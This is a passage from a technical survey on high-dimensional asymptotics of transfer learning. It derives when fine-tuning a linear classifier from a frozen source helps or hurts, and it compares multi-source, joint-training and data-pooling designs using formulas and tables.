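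They begin with regression, where the label is a linear function of the features plus noise of variance σ². Suppose the pre-trained weights have prediction error E before fine-tuning. If all features have equal variance, the error afterwards is

(1 − 1/η)E + σ²/(η − 1)

The first term is the old error in the directions the target data do not span. The second is the error added by fitting noisy labels exactly, and it goes to infinity as n approaches p. With E = 1 and σ = 0.5, the error is lowest at p = 2n, where it is 0.75. At p = 1.25n, with more target data, it is 1.2, which is worse than not fine-tuning. If σ² is at least E, fine-tuning to an exact fit does not help at any ratio p/n above 1. The formula is a lower bound when the features have unequal variances.

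For classification, Ghane and colleagues add a step before gradient descent. They rescale w̃ by the α that best predicts the target labels from the old classifier's scores. In our notation this α tends to c/(b + c²). It removes the arbitrary length of w̃ and leaves its direction unchanged. Taking γ to zero in the formula for κ and inserting this α gives

κ = (η − 1)(a + η)c / (ηb + c²) and h = 1 − 1/η

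Substituting these into the accuracy formula reproduces their result for classes with equal round noise. Their general theorem also allows the two classes to have different covariances, but it requires solving an equation numerically.

Ghane and colleagues count fine-tuning as a success if it beats the frozen source, which is not the same as beating a classifier trained on the target data alone. Write q = c/√b, so that the source's accuracy on the target task is Φ(q). When the target signal is very strong, the fine-tuned accuracy is

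Φ( (q + 1/q) √(η/(η − 1)) )

and fine-tuning always succeeds. If the source is below 84% accurate (q < 1), a worse source then gives a better final classifier. The reason is the rescaling step, which shrinks a poor source more, so that it interferes less with the target data's nearly perfect estimate of the mean.

At moderate signal strength, fine-tuning can help or hurt. Under the approximation for many more features than examples, it improves on the source only if a is above 1/2 and q² is below (2a − 1)/3. The simulations used a source with 30% error on target tasks with a = 0.4, 1 and 2.5. Fine-tuning increased the error at a = 0.4 and reduced it at a = 2.5. At a = 1, it increased the error when p/n was small and reduced it when p/n was larger. The simulated errors closely matched the formula for Gaussian, Bernoulli and chi-squared features. Even at a = 2.5, the formula predicts that fine-tuning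 increases the error if p is below about 1.2n, because h goes to zero as p approaches n.

### Choosing α from the target data

To compute α* we need a, b and c. The length of w̃ is known exactly. We can estimate c with the old classifier's average score on the signed target points. This average has a standard deviation of √(b/n), which is 0.039 with 40 examples. Since c is 0.153 at β = 0.9, the estimate is rough but usable.

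The target signal a is much harder to estimate. The natural estimate is ‖s̄‖² − η, and its standard deviation is about √(2p)/n when p is much larger than n. With 1000 features and 40 examples, the standard deviation is 1.1 and the true value of a is 0.64, so the estimate would often be negative. Choosing α by measured accuracy is no easier, since accuracy on 40 held-out examples has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points and the best α improves accuracy by only 2.5 points.

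The rescaling rule of Ghane and colleagues uses only b and c, so it needs no estimate of the target signal. At β = 0.9 it gives α = 1.8, less than half the best value. With a vanishing penalty, this α yields 72.4% accuracy, compared with 70.4% at α = 1 and 73.0% at the best α, so the rule achieves most of the possible gain.

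## When does a pre-trained classifier help, and when does it hurt?

In the illustration with 40 target examples, ordinary fine-tuning helped when the two tasks were closely related and hurt when the source pointed partly the wrong way. We can use the accuracy formula to find where fine-tuning starts to hurt. We first set h = 1, which ignores the noise in the estimated covariance, and bring h back later.

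### Source, target data, or both

With h = 1, the accuracy of each option is Φ of a number whose square is

target data alone (κ = 0): a²/(a + η)

frozen source alone (κ → ∞): aρ²

best mix (κ = κ*): a[a(1 − ρ²) + ηρ²] / [a(1 − ρ²) + η]

Here a is the squared target signal strength and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the frozen vector w̃ and the target mean. If ρ is positive, the source alone beats the target data alone exactly when

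ρ² > a/(a + η)

The right-hand side is the squared cosine of the angle between the target average s̄ and the target mean, so the better option is whichever vector makes the smaller angle with the target mean. The threshold falls as η grows, because a mediocre source is good enough when target examples are scarce.

The table uses a target signal strength of 1 and ρ = 0.7. The best possible accuracy is 84.1%. The last two columns assume w̃ has length 1.

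| p/n | Target data alone | Source alone | Best mix | Best weight κ* | Break-even weight κ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.8% | 75.8% | 76.3% | 13.7 | none |
| 1 | 76.0% | 75.8% | 79.2% | 1.37 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 83.0% | 75.8% | 83.1% | 0.137 | 0.30 |

The best mix is 3.2 points better than either classifier alone at p = n, where the two are about equally good. In the other rows it beats the better classifier by half a point or less. This is because the squared cotangents of the two angles in the previous section, a/η and ρ²/(1 − ρ²), add up to the squared cotangent for the best mix. If one is ten times the other, the smaller one hardly changes the sum.

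### What a source is worth in target examples

Since a/η equals na/p, the sum is proportional to the number of target examples plus a constant:

a/η + ρ²/(1 − ρ²) = (a/p)(n + n₀), where n₀ = pρ²/(a(1 − ρ²))

The best mix is therefore exactly as accurate as averaging n + n₀ target examples, so a pre-trained classifier is worth n₀ extra examples, however many we already have. In the table, where p = 1000, n₀ is 961. That many extra examples help a lot when we have only 100 target examples, but little when we have 10,000.

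If the tasks are identical and the source classifier is the average of N signed points, n₀ equals N. For related but different tasks, n₀ can be much smaller.

### When too much source weight hurts

The best mix is never worse than the target data alone, so a source can hurt only if it gets the wrong weight. Setting the accuracy at weight κ equal to the accuracy at κ = 0 gives the break-even weight

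κ₀ = 2acη / (a²b − c²(a + η))

where b = ‖w̃‖² and c = w̃·μ_β, as before. The denominator is positive exactly when ρ² is below the threshold a/(a + η). In that case a source weight between 0 and κ₀ helps, and a larger one hurts. Above the threshold there is no break-even point and every positive weight helps, since even the limit of infinite weight, the source alone, beats the target data alone.

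A weight that helps can start to hurt as we collect more target data. At p = n in the table, the best weight is 1.37. If we keep that weight after collecting ten times as many target examples, accuracy is 81.2%, compared with 83.0% from the target data alone.

The weight does not need to be precise, though. Dividing κ₀ by κ* gives

κ₀/κ* = 2 / (1 − (η/a) · ρ²/(1 − ρ²))

which is greater than 2 whenever κ₀ exists. A weight up to twice the best one therefore never does worse than the target data alone. By a similar calculation, a weight of at least half the best one never does worse than the source alone. At p = n in the table, halving or doubling the best weight costs 0.4 points, leaving accuracy at 78.8%. This is reassuring because κ* depends on the target signal strength, which is hard to estimate from a few examples.

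*Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit of the same kind for linear regression trained jointly on a main task and several auxiliary tasks. The auxiliary tasks help exactly when their total weight is below this limit. There is no limit if their combined label noise is low enough to make up for the differences between the tasks.

### Relatedness and source quality

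The alignment ρ combines two things that have different remedies. For a ridge source, substituting the earlier expressions for b and c gives

ρ = (cosine between μ and μ_β) × √( h̃‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + η̃) )

The first factor is how related the two tasks are, which depends only on their true means. The second is the quality of the source classifier w̃, which is the cosine of the angle between w̃ and the source task's mean. Accuracy on the source task is Φ(‖μ‖ × quality), so the source task alone is enough to measure quality.

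A closely related source can be nearly useless if it was trained badly. For example, suppose the signal strengths are 1, p = 1000, and both sources are averages of signed points. A source with relatedness 0.9 but only 100 training examples has ρ = 0.27 and is worth 79 target examples, while one with relatedness 0.5 and 10,000 training examples has ρ = 0.48 and is worth 294. At the extreme, a source trained by least squares with N = p and almost no penalty has h̃ close to zero, so its quality is close to zero even if the two tasks are identical.

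More source data improves quality but cannot make the tasks more related. The next table uses the earlier illustration, where both signal strengths are 0.8, the source penalty is 2 and β is the relatedness.

| Relatedness β | Worth with 5000 source examples | Worth with unlimited source examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4600 target examples | unlimited |
| 0.9 | 2390 | 6660 |
| 0.5 | 360 | 520 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 65 |

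At β = 0.2, the whole source dataset helps about as much as the 40 target examples, and unlimited source data would add the equivalent of only 17 more target examples.

The source penalty γ̃ affects ρ only through h̃, which increases with γ̃, so the penalty that gives the best accuracy on the source task also gives the best transfer. Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, reaches the opposite conclusion for regression, where the target penalty pulls the weights towards the source weights without rescaling them. The best source penalty for transfer is larger than the best one for the source task if the target weights' component along the source weights is shorter than the source weights. In a simulation with 500 features, the ratio of the best penalty for transfer to the best one for the source task was about 1.6 when that component was 0.8 times the length of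 the source weights, and about 0.7 when it was 1.2 times the length.

The difference comes from the length of the source vector. In regression the length matters, and a larger source penalty shortens a vector that is too long for the target task. If we could also choose α freely, α would set the length. In Hedges's model with equal noise, the source-optimal penalty would then again be best for transfer, because it gives the most accurate direction too. Hedges also found that small neural networks needed stronger regularisation for transfer than for the source task. Transfer accuracy on handwritten digits peaked at a weight decay of about 10⁻², and source accuracy at about 10⁻⁵. Those networks learn their own features, so a mismatch in length is only one possible explanation.

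### Unrelated and opposed sources

If ρ = 0, the best weight is zero and the accuracy at any other weight is

Φ( a / √(a + η + κ²b) )

The source adds κ²b to η, which has the same effect as discarding target examples. In the illustration with γ = 0.1 and β = 0, ordinary fine-tuning has κ = 24.7, which raises the effective η from 25 to about 62. The classifier is as accurate as if it had been trained on about 16 target examples instead of 40.

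Reversing the sign of a source with negative ρ makes it as informative as a source with positive ρ of the same size, because the accuracy at the best weight depends only on ρ². If ρ were −0.7 in the p/n = 10 case of the first table, a weight of −13.7 would still give 76.3% accuracy. A weight of +13.7 would give 26%, and a weight of only +1.43 would be enough to bring accuracy down to 50%.

We can estimate the sign of ρ from the old classifier's average score on the signed target points. The estimate is correct with probability Φ(|ρ|√(na)). In the illustration with 40 examples, this probability is 81% at β = 0.2 and above 99.9% at β = 0.9, so the sign is most uncertain for sources that would contribute little anyway.

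### Does the answer depend on how much target data there is?

In the classification model, whether transfer helps depends on the amount of target data, because the threshold a/(a + η) rises as n grows. Hedges finds no such dependence in regression with equal noise in every direction, so if transfer helps with 10 target examples, it also helps with 10,000. Both methods compared use the same target penalty, but one pulls the weights towards the source weights and the other pulls them towards zero. With equal noise, the error that this pull adds is proportional to the squared distance between the point it pulls towards and the true target weights. So transfer helps exactly when the source weights are closer than zero to the true target weights, regardless of the amount of target data.

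Hedges's exact condition for a source fitted without a penalty is correct, but the limiting version for a ridge source wrongly replaces the square of a resolvent with the square of its deterministic equivalent. When p > N and the source penalty goes to zero, the limiting version's noise term therefore goes to infinity, while the exact condition stays finite. The mistake does not affect the independence from target data, which follows from the distance argument alone.

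The two models give different results because pulling the weights towards zero affects them differently. In regression it makes the predictions too small, so the method without transfer is also biased. In classification it only shortens the weight vector, and with equal noise the direction stays right on average. Pulling towards an imperfect source biases the direction. In the illustration with β = 0.5 and a fixed penalty γ = 1, ordinary fine-tuning beats training on the target data alone only up to about 3850 target examples. With unlimited target data, fine-tuning would reach 77.7% accuracy, compared with 78.8% without the source. Lowering the penalty as the amount of target data grows avoids this loss.

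A threshold that rises with target data also appears in regression if the method copies weights outright. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, copy a random share of the source weights, keep them fixed and train the rest on the target data. For least squares without a penalty, copying helps only if the cosine between the two true weight vectors exceeds a threshold. When the labels are the positive part of a linear function of the features, the threshold is

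1 − ½ ( 1/(n/p − 1) − 1/(N/p − 1) )

The threshold is 0.67 with two target and four source examples per feature, and 0.97 with ten and twenty. Copying never helps if the target dataset is larger than the source dataset. In the paper's example, the best share to copy jumps from none to all at the threshold.

The jump happens because there is no intermediate weight to choose. Dhifallah and Lu also study a penalty that pulls the target weights towards the source weights, and in their example with the logistic loss it has lower error than copying half the weights. In the mixture model with a freely chosen κ, the best weight shrinks in proportion to η as target data accumulate, and the benefit of the source fades gradually. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) describes a similar dependence on target data for fine-tuning on features from a pre-trained network.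 Transfer helps most when target data are scarce and the tasks are similar. If the target task also overlaps with the noise in those features, training from scratch can work better once there is enough data.

### When the resolvent cancels the gain

Now let h be below 1. All classifiers trained on the target data with the same penalty have the same factor √h, so the best weight and the break-even weight do not change. The frozen source has no such factor, since nobody has multiplied it by the target resolvent. Fine-tuning at the best weight therefore beats leaving the source alone only if

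h > ρ²[a(1 − ρ²) + η] / [a(1 − ρ²) + ηρ²]

For the first row of the first table (p/n = 10), this requires h above 0.952, which means a penalty γ above about 4.1. With almost no penalty, h is 0.9 and the best mix is 75.2% accurate, slightly worse than the frozen source at 75.8%. At p = n, h must be above 0.74, which means γ above about 0.47. The threshold is highest when the source is much better than the target data, because the target data then add little and the resolvent can easily cancel that gain.

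### Why this model favours a very large penalty

In the isotropic model, the best choice is to let γ go to infinity and reduce α in proportion to 1/γ. Then h tends to 1, αγ tends to κ*, and the fine-tuned classifier points along s̄ + κ*w̃, the average of the signed target points plus a multiple of the old weight vector. As with ridge classifiers, leaving out the covariance matrix is optimal because there are no real correlations to correct for. Dobriban and Wager remark that the ridge penalty is only a heuristic in classification, whereas in regression with random weights it follows from Bayes' rule. This is why regression has a finite best penalty even when the noise is equal in every direction.

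Averaging can perform best even when the noise is unequal. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) derives an upper bound on the error for a class of covariances it calls the balanced ensemble, which includes some with unequal eigenvalues. Within this class, the bound always falls as the penalty grows, approaching the bound for averaging.

However, small changes to the noise make the best penalty finite. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2023) studies data in which each example has its own random noise variance and the overall covariance is the identity. With equally large classes, the best ridge penalty is finite and depends on n/p, and it goes to infinity only as the variances become equal and the data become Gaussian. In the paper's equations for a ridge classifier, an example with noise variance Δ has a weight proportional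 to 1/(1 + vΔ), where v is positive and shrinks as the penalty grows. A finite penalty is better because it gives noisier examples less weight, while an infinite one weights all examples equally.

### What equal noise hides

For fine-tuning, the main drawback of assuming equal noise is that it leaves out one way a source dataset can help. When the noise is unequal, the ideal weight vector Σ⁻¹μ_β depends on the noise covariance Σ. A few target examples give a poor estimate of Σ, but a large source dataset with the same noise can give a good one.

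In the earlier example, half the directions have noise variance 0.1 and half have 1.9, and both means have length 1 and are spread evenly across directions. Averaging the target points at p/n = 10 gives 59.0% accuracy. Multiplying the average by Σ⁻¹, with Σ learned from the source data without its labels, raises accuracy to 91.1%. To calculate this, we rescale the features so that the noise is equal in every direction, which raises the signal strength from 1 to 2.29 and lets us apply the earlier formulas.

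A source vector learned from unlimited data already contains Σ⁻¹. At a relatedness of 0.7, it is 94.6% accurate on the target task, compared with 75.8% under equal noise. Adding the rescaled target average at the best weight raises accuracy to 96.2%. Adding the plain average, as in the infinite-penalty rule, leaves it at 94.6%.

Target data alone can supply part of this information. If the quiet and noisy directions are individual features, a hundred examples are enough to estimate each variance to within about 14%. Dividing each coordinate of the average by its estimated variance is called the independence rule, because it ignores correlations between features. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* cites a 2004 result by Bickel and Levina that, under broad conditions, this rule greatly outperforms Fisher's discriminant when there are many features.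 Fisher's discriminant estimates the full covariance. But if the quiet directions are combinations of many features, the independence rule cannot find them, and the source is the only place to learn them.

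## What if there are several sources, or the source data are still available?

So far, only one frozen weight vector has been kept from pre-training. Someone adapting a model may instead have several frozen classifiers, or may still have the source datasets and be able to train on all the data at once. The accuracy formulas extend to both cases. They show that the source data add very little to a well-trained frozen classifier when the noise is equal in every direction, but can help much more when it is unequal.

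### Several frozen classifiers

El Firdoussi extends the fine-tuning model to K frozen classifiers w̃₁, …, w̃_K, each multiplied by its own scale α_k, and characterises the best scales. We can derive them with the argument for a single source, because the frozen vectors enter the fine-tuned classifier only through the sum Σ α_k w̃_k. The classifier points along Q_c(s̄ + Σ κ_k w̃_k), where each source weight κ_k is proportional to α_k. Let c be the list of inner products c_k = w̃_k·μ_β, and let B be the K × K matrix with entries w̃_j·w̃_k. The best source weights are

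κ* = η B⁻¹c / (a − c·B⁻¹c)

With K = 1 this is the earlier formula for κ*. The vector B⁻¹c does not depend on η or γ, so the best split between the sources is the same for any number of target examples and any penalty. The number of target examples affects only the total weight. The best accuracy is given by the single-source formula with ρ² replaced by c·B⁻¹c/a, the squared cosine of the angle between the target mean and the nearest combination of frozen vectors.

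How much a second source adds depends on how its error compares with the first source's, where a source's error is the part of its weight vector perpendicular to the target mean. Suppose the target signal strength is 1, p = 1000, and two sources each have an alignment of 0.7, so each is worth 961 target examples. If their errors are perpendicular, together they are worth 1922 examples. If their errors are identical, the second source adds nothing. If their errors are opposite, the average of the two weight vectors points exactly along the target mean.

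Even a source with zero alignment can help. If it points along another source's error, subtracting it cancels that error. Ranking sources one at a time by alignment can therefore discard a useful source.

The weights have to come from the target examples, and this gets harder as K grows. As with a single source, we can estimate c_k by w̃_k·s̄. Using these estimates in B⁻¹c amounts to projecting the target average s̄ onto the space that the sources span. This leaves a classification problem with K features instead of p, and the accuracy of the resulting mix of sources is about

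Φ( q / √(q + K/n) ), where q = c·B⁻¹c

In the illustration with 40 target examples, the single source at β = 0.9 has q = 0.39 and is 73.3% accurate. If ten sources were needed to reach the same q, the estimated mix would be about 68.6% accurate, still far better than the 55.0% from estimating 1000 weights with the same 40 examples.

### Training on all the data at once

Tiomoko and colleagues give exact results for joint training. Their method, a multi-task least-squares support vector machine, gives task i the weight vector w₀ + vᵢ, where all tasks share w₀. It chooses all the vectors together by minimising

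Σᵢ Σ (y − (w₀ + vᵢ)·x)² + γ₀‖w₀‖² + Σᵢ γᵢ‖vᵢ‖²

where the inner sum runs over the examples of task i. (The paper writes the penalties as reciprocals.) If γ₀ is much larger than the γᵢ, w₀ shrinks to zero and each task learns separately. If the γᵢ are much larger, the vᵢ shrink to zero and all tasks share one classifier. Fine-tuning is similar, except that it fixes the shared part in advance, using the source data alone.

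Setting the gradient to zero gives the classifier for the target task t:

w₀ + v_t = (1/γ₀ + 1/γ_t) Σ_target r x + (1/γ₀) Σ_sources r x

where r is an example's residual, its label minus its fitted score. When the penalties are large, the residuals approach the labels. With one source and labels of ±1, the target classifier then points along s̄ plus κ times the source average, where

κ = (N/n) · γ_t/(γ₀ + γ_t)

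This weight is positive no matter how the two tasks are related. An unrelated source adds variance to the scores without moving the classes apart, and an opposed source moves them closer together. Tiomoko and colleagues therefore identify the ±1 labels as a cause of negative transfer.

Their remedy is to give each task its own label values. If the source labels are ±τ and the target labels remain ±1, κ is multiplied by τ. With both penalties large, all tasks sharing one classifier, equal signal strengths ‖μ‖ and relatedness β, the formula for κ* gives

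τ* = β / (1 + (N/p)‖μ‖²(1 − β²))

The table applies this to the illustration, with 5000 source examples, 40 target examples and a signal strength of 0.8. The target data alone give 55.0%.

| Relatedness β | Accuracy with ±1 source labels | Best source label τ* | Accuracy with best labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73.6% | 0.56 | 73.6% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 0.15 | 64.2% |
| 0.2 | 55.8% | 0.05 | 57.4% |
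| 0 | 50.2% | 0 | 55.0% |
| −0.5 | 36.5% | −0.15 | 64.2% |

With a closely related source, the choice of labels hardly matters, because the 40 target examples carry little information at any weight. With an unrelated source, ±1 labels reduce the accuracy almost to chance. A moderately related source with ±1 labels can also hurt once there are more target examples. At β = 0.5 with 1000 target examples, the target data alone give 69.1%, ±1 labels give 67.0% and the best labels give 70.8%.

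For a single positively related source, tuning γ₀ would work as well as correcting the labels, since it can set κ to any value between 0 and N/n. But no choice of γ₀ makes κ negative, and γ₀ gives examples from every source the same weight. Correcting the labels therefore matters most when there are several sources of different quality, or when a source might be opposed to the target.

Tiomoko and colleagues prove a more general result that holds for any penalties. With identity covariance, the score of a new example is asymptotically Gaussian, and its mean and variance depend only on the penalties, the sample sizes and the inner products between the tasks' mean differences. The squared gap between the two classes' mean scores, divided by the variance, is a ratio of two quadratic forms in the label values. The best labels therefore solve a small linear system with two unknowns per task. The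 theorem also gives the best decision threshold, which is usually not zero if the classes differ in size.

The inner products have to be estimated. The paper's statement that one or two examples per class are enough when p is large cannot be right when every feature has noise of variance 1, because the inner product of two independent noise vectors has a standard deviation of √p, or 32 for 1000 features. The estimates become accurate when the number of examples per task is comparable to p. With 40 target examples, the target's own signal strength remains hard to estimate, as it was for fine-tuning.

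### Tests of the corrected labels

In one experiment, the target task was to distinguish handwritten 1s from 4s with ten images of each, and the source was another pair of digits with 100 images of each. With 5 versus 9 as the source, the best labels were ±0.28 for the source and ±0.65 for the target. Swapping the order of the source digits only reversed the sign of the source labels. With 8 versus 3, which was nearly unrelated to the target, the source labels fell to 0.04 in size. When Tiomoko and colleagues added source tasks one at a time, the error sometimes rose with ±1 labels but never with corrected labels.

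They also used a standard benchmark of object photographs from four collections, with each ordered pair of collections as source and target. On features from a pre-trained image network, mean accuracy over the 12 pairs rose from 91.7% with ±1 labels to 94.7% with corrected labels, and the best competing method reached 93.1%. About three quarters of the improvement came from the three pairs with the same target collection. On weaker, hand-designed features, the mean rose from 65.6% to 69.9%. Neither comparison includes a classifier trained on the target data alone, so these results don't show how often either kind of label beats ignoring the source.

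*PCA-based Multi Task Learning* (Tiomoko, Couillet and Pascal, 2021) gives a simpler method that comes with that baseline. It replaces the support vector machine with supervised principal component analysis, which looks for directions in which the data vary together with the labels. With two classes, the only such direction is the sum of the examples weighted by their labels, so the method averages the examples using a separate label value for each task. The formula for τ* above is the two-task case.

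They tested it on photographs from three collections, again with features from a pre-trained network. The ±1 labels gave lower accuracy than the target data alone on three of the six source–target pairs, and an almost identical mean (90.1%). Corrected labels gave higher accuracy than the target data alone on all six pairs, with a mean of 91.5%. The multi-task support vector machine had a slightly higher mean (91.9%), but in a timing test with 2048 features and 4096 examples it took 27 minutes, while the PCA method took two seconds.

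The paper also reports that the PCA method with the best labels reaches the Bayes-optimal error when the noise is equal in every direction. With identity covariance, the average of a task's signed points and the number of examples contain all the information the data give about the task's mean, so someone who has both for each source gains nothing from the individual examples. In this model, joint training with the best labels produces the same classifier as fine-tuning from the source average with a very large penalty and the best scale. Access to the source data helps only if the frozen classifier was badly trained, because one can then replace it with the average.

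### Mixing classifiers when the noise is unequal

This argument fails when the noise covariance Σ is not the identity, since the source examples then also carry information about Σ. Zhang, Auddy and Li (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Regularized Random-effects Linear Discriminant Analysis*, study this case for several populations that share one unknown Σ. For each population k they compute the discriminant direction d_k = Q_k s̄_k, where s̄_k is the average signed point and Q_k is the resolvent of the population's own within-class covariance. They then classify target examples with the mixture Σ ω_k d_k, in which the target is one of the populations. As in the work of Dobriban and Wager, the class means have random coordinates, here correlated across populations. The limiting error is

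Φ( −u·ω / √(ω·Aω) )

In our notation, the entries of u and A are the limits of

u_k = (μ_k·μ_β) · (1/p) tr Q_k

A_kk = ‖μ_k‖² · (1/p) tr(Q_kΣQ_k) + (1/n_k) tr(Q_kΣQ_kΣ)

A_jk = (μ_j·μ_k) · (1/p) tr(Q_jQ_kΣ) for j ≠ k

The vector u contains the signal that each direction contributes, and A contains the variances and covariances of the directions' scores. The best weights are ω* = A⁻¹u. Zhang and colleagues obtain them by matching the ideal classifier's scores as closely as possible in mean square, and prove that the same weights minimise the classification error. (They also remark that a source's weight grows without limit as its signal fades. Their formula implies the opposite: the weight of a very weak source tends to zero.)

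Mixing the trained source and target classifiers has an advantage over fine-tuning even when the noise is equal. Mixing does not multiply the frozen source vector by the target's resolvent, so the best mixture is never worse than either classifier alone. With a target signal strength of 1, an alignment of 0.7, p = n and a target penalty of 0.1, the target ridge classifier is 68.6% accurate and the frozen source 75.8%. Fine-tuning at its best scale gives 71.1%, and the best mixture gives 77.3%. A very large target penalty raises both fine-tuning and mixing to 79.2%, but when the noise is unequal, such a penalty discards the covariance information.

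A shared Σ also lets us pool the covariance estimates, so that every direction uses one resolvent built from all the populations. Even a source whose classes are unrelated to the target's can then help, as in the earlier example with quiet and noisy directions. But a pooled resolvent turns all the directions in the same way, whereas separate resolvents have independent errors, which partly cancel in the mixture. Zhang and colleagues calculate that separate estimates are better when each population has many examples per feature, and that the pooled estimate is better when p/n is large.

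One can choose the weights to minimise the classification error, or to bring the mixture as close as possible to the ideal weight vector Σ⁻¹μ_β. These goals coincide when Σ is the identity, but differ when the noise is unequal. The second is more robust, since it minimises the worst-case squared difference from the ideal scores over test distributions of bounded size. It did better in a simulation where the test and training data had different covariances. However, it requires an estimate of the average inverse eigenvalue of Σ, and the paper provides one only when the populations together have more examples than features.

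Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on the blood proteins of 2182 patients at seven hospital sites, predicting cardiovascular disease within ten years. They treated each site in turn as the target and used the 500, 1000 or 1500 most predictive proteins as features. The version with a pooled covariance and error-minimising weights ranked patients better than both the target-only classifier and a classifier trained on the combined data in 20 of the 21 comparisons. With 1500 proteins, its area under the ROC curve (the chance that a patient who develops the disease scores above one who does not) averaged 0.79, against 0.56 for the target data alone and 0.55 for the combined data. Each test set has only about 62 patients, four or five of whom developed the disease, so the individual figures are very noisy, and the consistency of the improvement across sites is better evidence than its size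 in any one comparison.

### Pooling without weights

The simplest design merges the datasets and weights every example equally. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, calculate when this helps in linear regression. Their estimator is a two-layer linear network with one shared weight vector and one scalar per task. If the tasks share most of their signal, the two scalars are nearly equal, and the network amounts to least squares on the merged data. If the shared layer has two or more units, the network can fit each task separately, and nothing transfers.

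Suppose that n exceeds p, that the labels have noise variance σ², and that the true weight vectors of the two tasks are a squared distance d² apart. With equal variance in every feature and M = n + N examples in total, the limiting excess error on the target task is

d² · N[N(M − p) + pn] / (M²(M − p)) + σ²p/(M − p)

The first term is the bias from the difference between the tasks, and it grows with N. The second term is the variance, and it shrinks. Whether the source data help depends on how d² compares with two thresholds:

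- If d² is at most σ²p/(n − p), any amount of source data helps.
- If d² lies between σ²p/(n − p) and σ²n/(n − p), source data help only up to a certain amount.
- If d² is larger still, any amount of source data hurts.

The lower threshold is the excess error of least squares on the target data alone. This makes sense because, with unlimited source data, the merged fit becomes the source weight vector, whose error is d². The upper threshold, which determines whether a few source examples help, is larger by σ², the noise variance of one label.

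In the middle case, the error falls and then rises as source data accumulate. With p = 100, n = 300, σ = 0.5 and d² = 0.18, training on the target data alone gives an excess error of 0.125. Adding 200 source examples reduces it to 0.102, but with about 840 it is back at 0.125, and with unlimited source data it is 0.18. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest adding source data in portions and stopping when performance drops. In 15 case studies on text classification with neural networks, this took 65% less computation than training on everything, with no loss of accuracy. In the mixture model, more source data never increase the error if they are given the best weight, so none need to be discarded.

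Yang and colleagues also find that a difference in feature covariance can help. They compare a source whose covariance matches the target's with sources whose variances are larger than the target's in half the directions and smaller by the same factors in the other half. If the source dataset is smaller than the target dataset, the mismatched sources reduce the error more. The target data already cover every direction, so the merged fit gains more from the high-variance directions than it loses in the others. If the source dataset is larger, the directions it covers poorly dominate the error, and a matching covariance is better.

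### Real and synthetic data

Synthetic examples, produced by a generative model, are a source dataset of unlimited size whose class means are slightly wrong. Suppose the signal strength is 1, there are 1000 features and 10,000 real examples, and the synthetic mean has a relatedness of 0.9 to the real one. Averaging the real data alone gives 83.0% accuracy. As we add more synthetic examples at full weight, they outweigh the real ones and accuracy falls to 81.6%. At the best weight, unlimited synthetic data raise accuracy from 83.0% to 83.3%. With only 1000 real examples, the real data alone give 76.0%, and synthetic data help at any weight.

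This assumes that the generator learned from other data. If someone fits the generator's mean to the same n real examples, the synthetic points centre on s̄ and contain no new information about μ. In this model, merging N of them with the real data adds only sampling noise, which multiplies η by 1 + nN/(n + N)². The increase peaks at 25% when N = n and shrinks towards zero as N grows further.

### Choosing between the designs

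The table lists what each design needs and where the formulas favour it.

| Design | Needed from the source | To be estimated | Favoured when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifiers with a scale each | Weight vectors | Alignment of each source; target signal strength | Noise is nearly equal, or the source data are gone |
| Joint training with corrected labels | Examples | Inner products between all the tasks' means | Noise is nearly equal, and sources vary in quality or may be opposed |
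| Weighted discriminant directions with pooled covariance | Examples | The same inner products, plus traces involving Σ | Noise is unequal but shared, and p/n is large |
| Merged data with equal weights | Examples | Nothing | Tasks are almost identical |

The source examples are less important than they appear from the table, because the designs that use squared loss depend on each dataset only through its size, average signed point and covariance matrix. With 1000 features, these summaries contain about half a million numbers, regardless of how many examples there were. An organisation that has to delete its source examples could keep the summaries and still use any of the four designs later.

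## Do real features behave like a Gaussian mixture?

Every formula so far assumes Gaussian noise, and real features are not Gaussian. The formulas could still hold if a classifier's error depends on the data only through the mean and covariance of each class, a property called universality. Where it holds, replacing the real data with a Gaussian mixture that has the same class means and covariances (the Gaussian surrogate) does not change the limiting errors. The surrogate keeps the covariance of the real data, so universality does not justify the fine-tuning formulas' assumption of equal noise in every direction.

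### Why a score can be Gaussian when the features are not

The score w·x is a sum of p terms, one per feature. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is close to Gaussian, whatever their distributions. Accuracy then depends only on the score's mean and variance, which follow from the class means and covariances.

The analysis of training relies on a second averaging effect. The leave-one-out argument requires qᵢ = (1/n) xᵢ·Q₋ᵢxᵢ to converge to the same value δ for every example. This happens for many kinds of noise because qᵢ sums contributions from all p features.

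The central limit theorem fails if one term in the sum is large. Suppose ‖μ‖ = 2 and p = 1000. If we spread the signal evenly and replace the Gaussian noise in each feature with a coin flip between +1 and −1, the score is still a sum of many small terms and the formulas still work. If we instead put the whole signal in one feature and give only that feature coin-flip noise, the feature times the label is always 3 or 1, so a classifier that uses it alone never makes a mistake. The Gaussian surrogate has the same means and covariances, but its best possible error is 2.3%.

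The table compares the errors of the averaging classifier in this example.

| p/n | Error of the Gaussian surrogate | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4% | below 0.01% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 34.7% | 34.7% |

The Gaussian formula is far off when data are plentiful but almost exact when they are scarce. The score's variance is ‖μ‖² + η, where ‖μ‖² comes from the single informative feature and η comes from errors in the weights, which are spread over all the features. At p = 10n, η makes up 71% of the variance, enough to mask the coin flip in the informative feature.

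### Evidence from generated images

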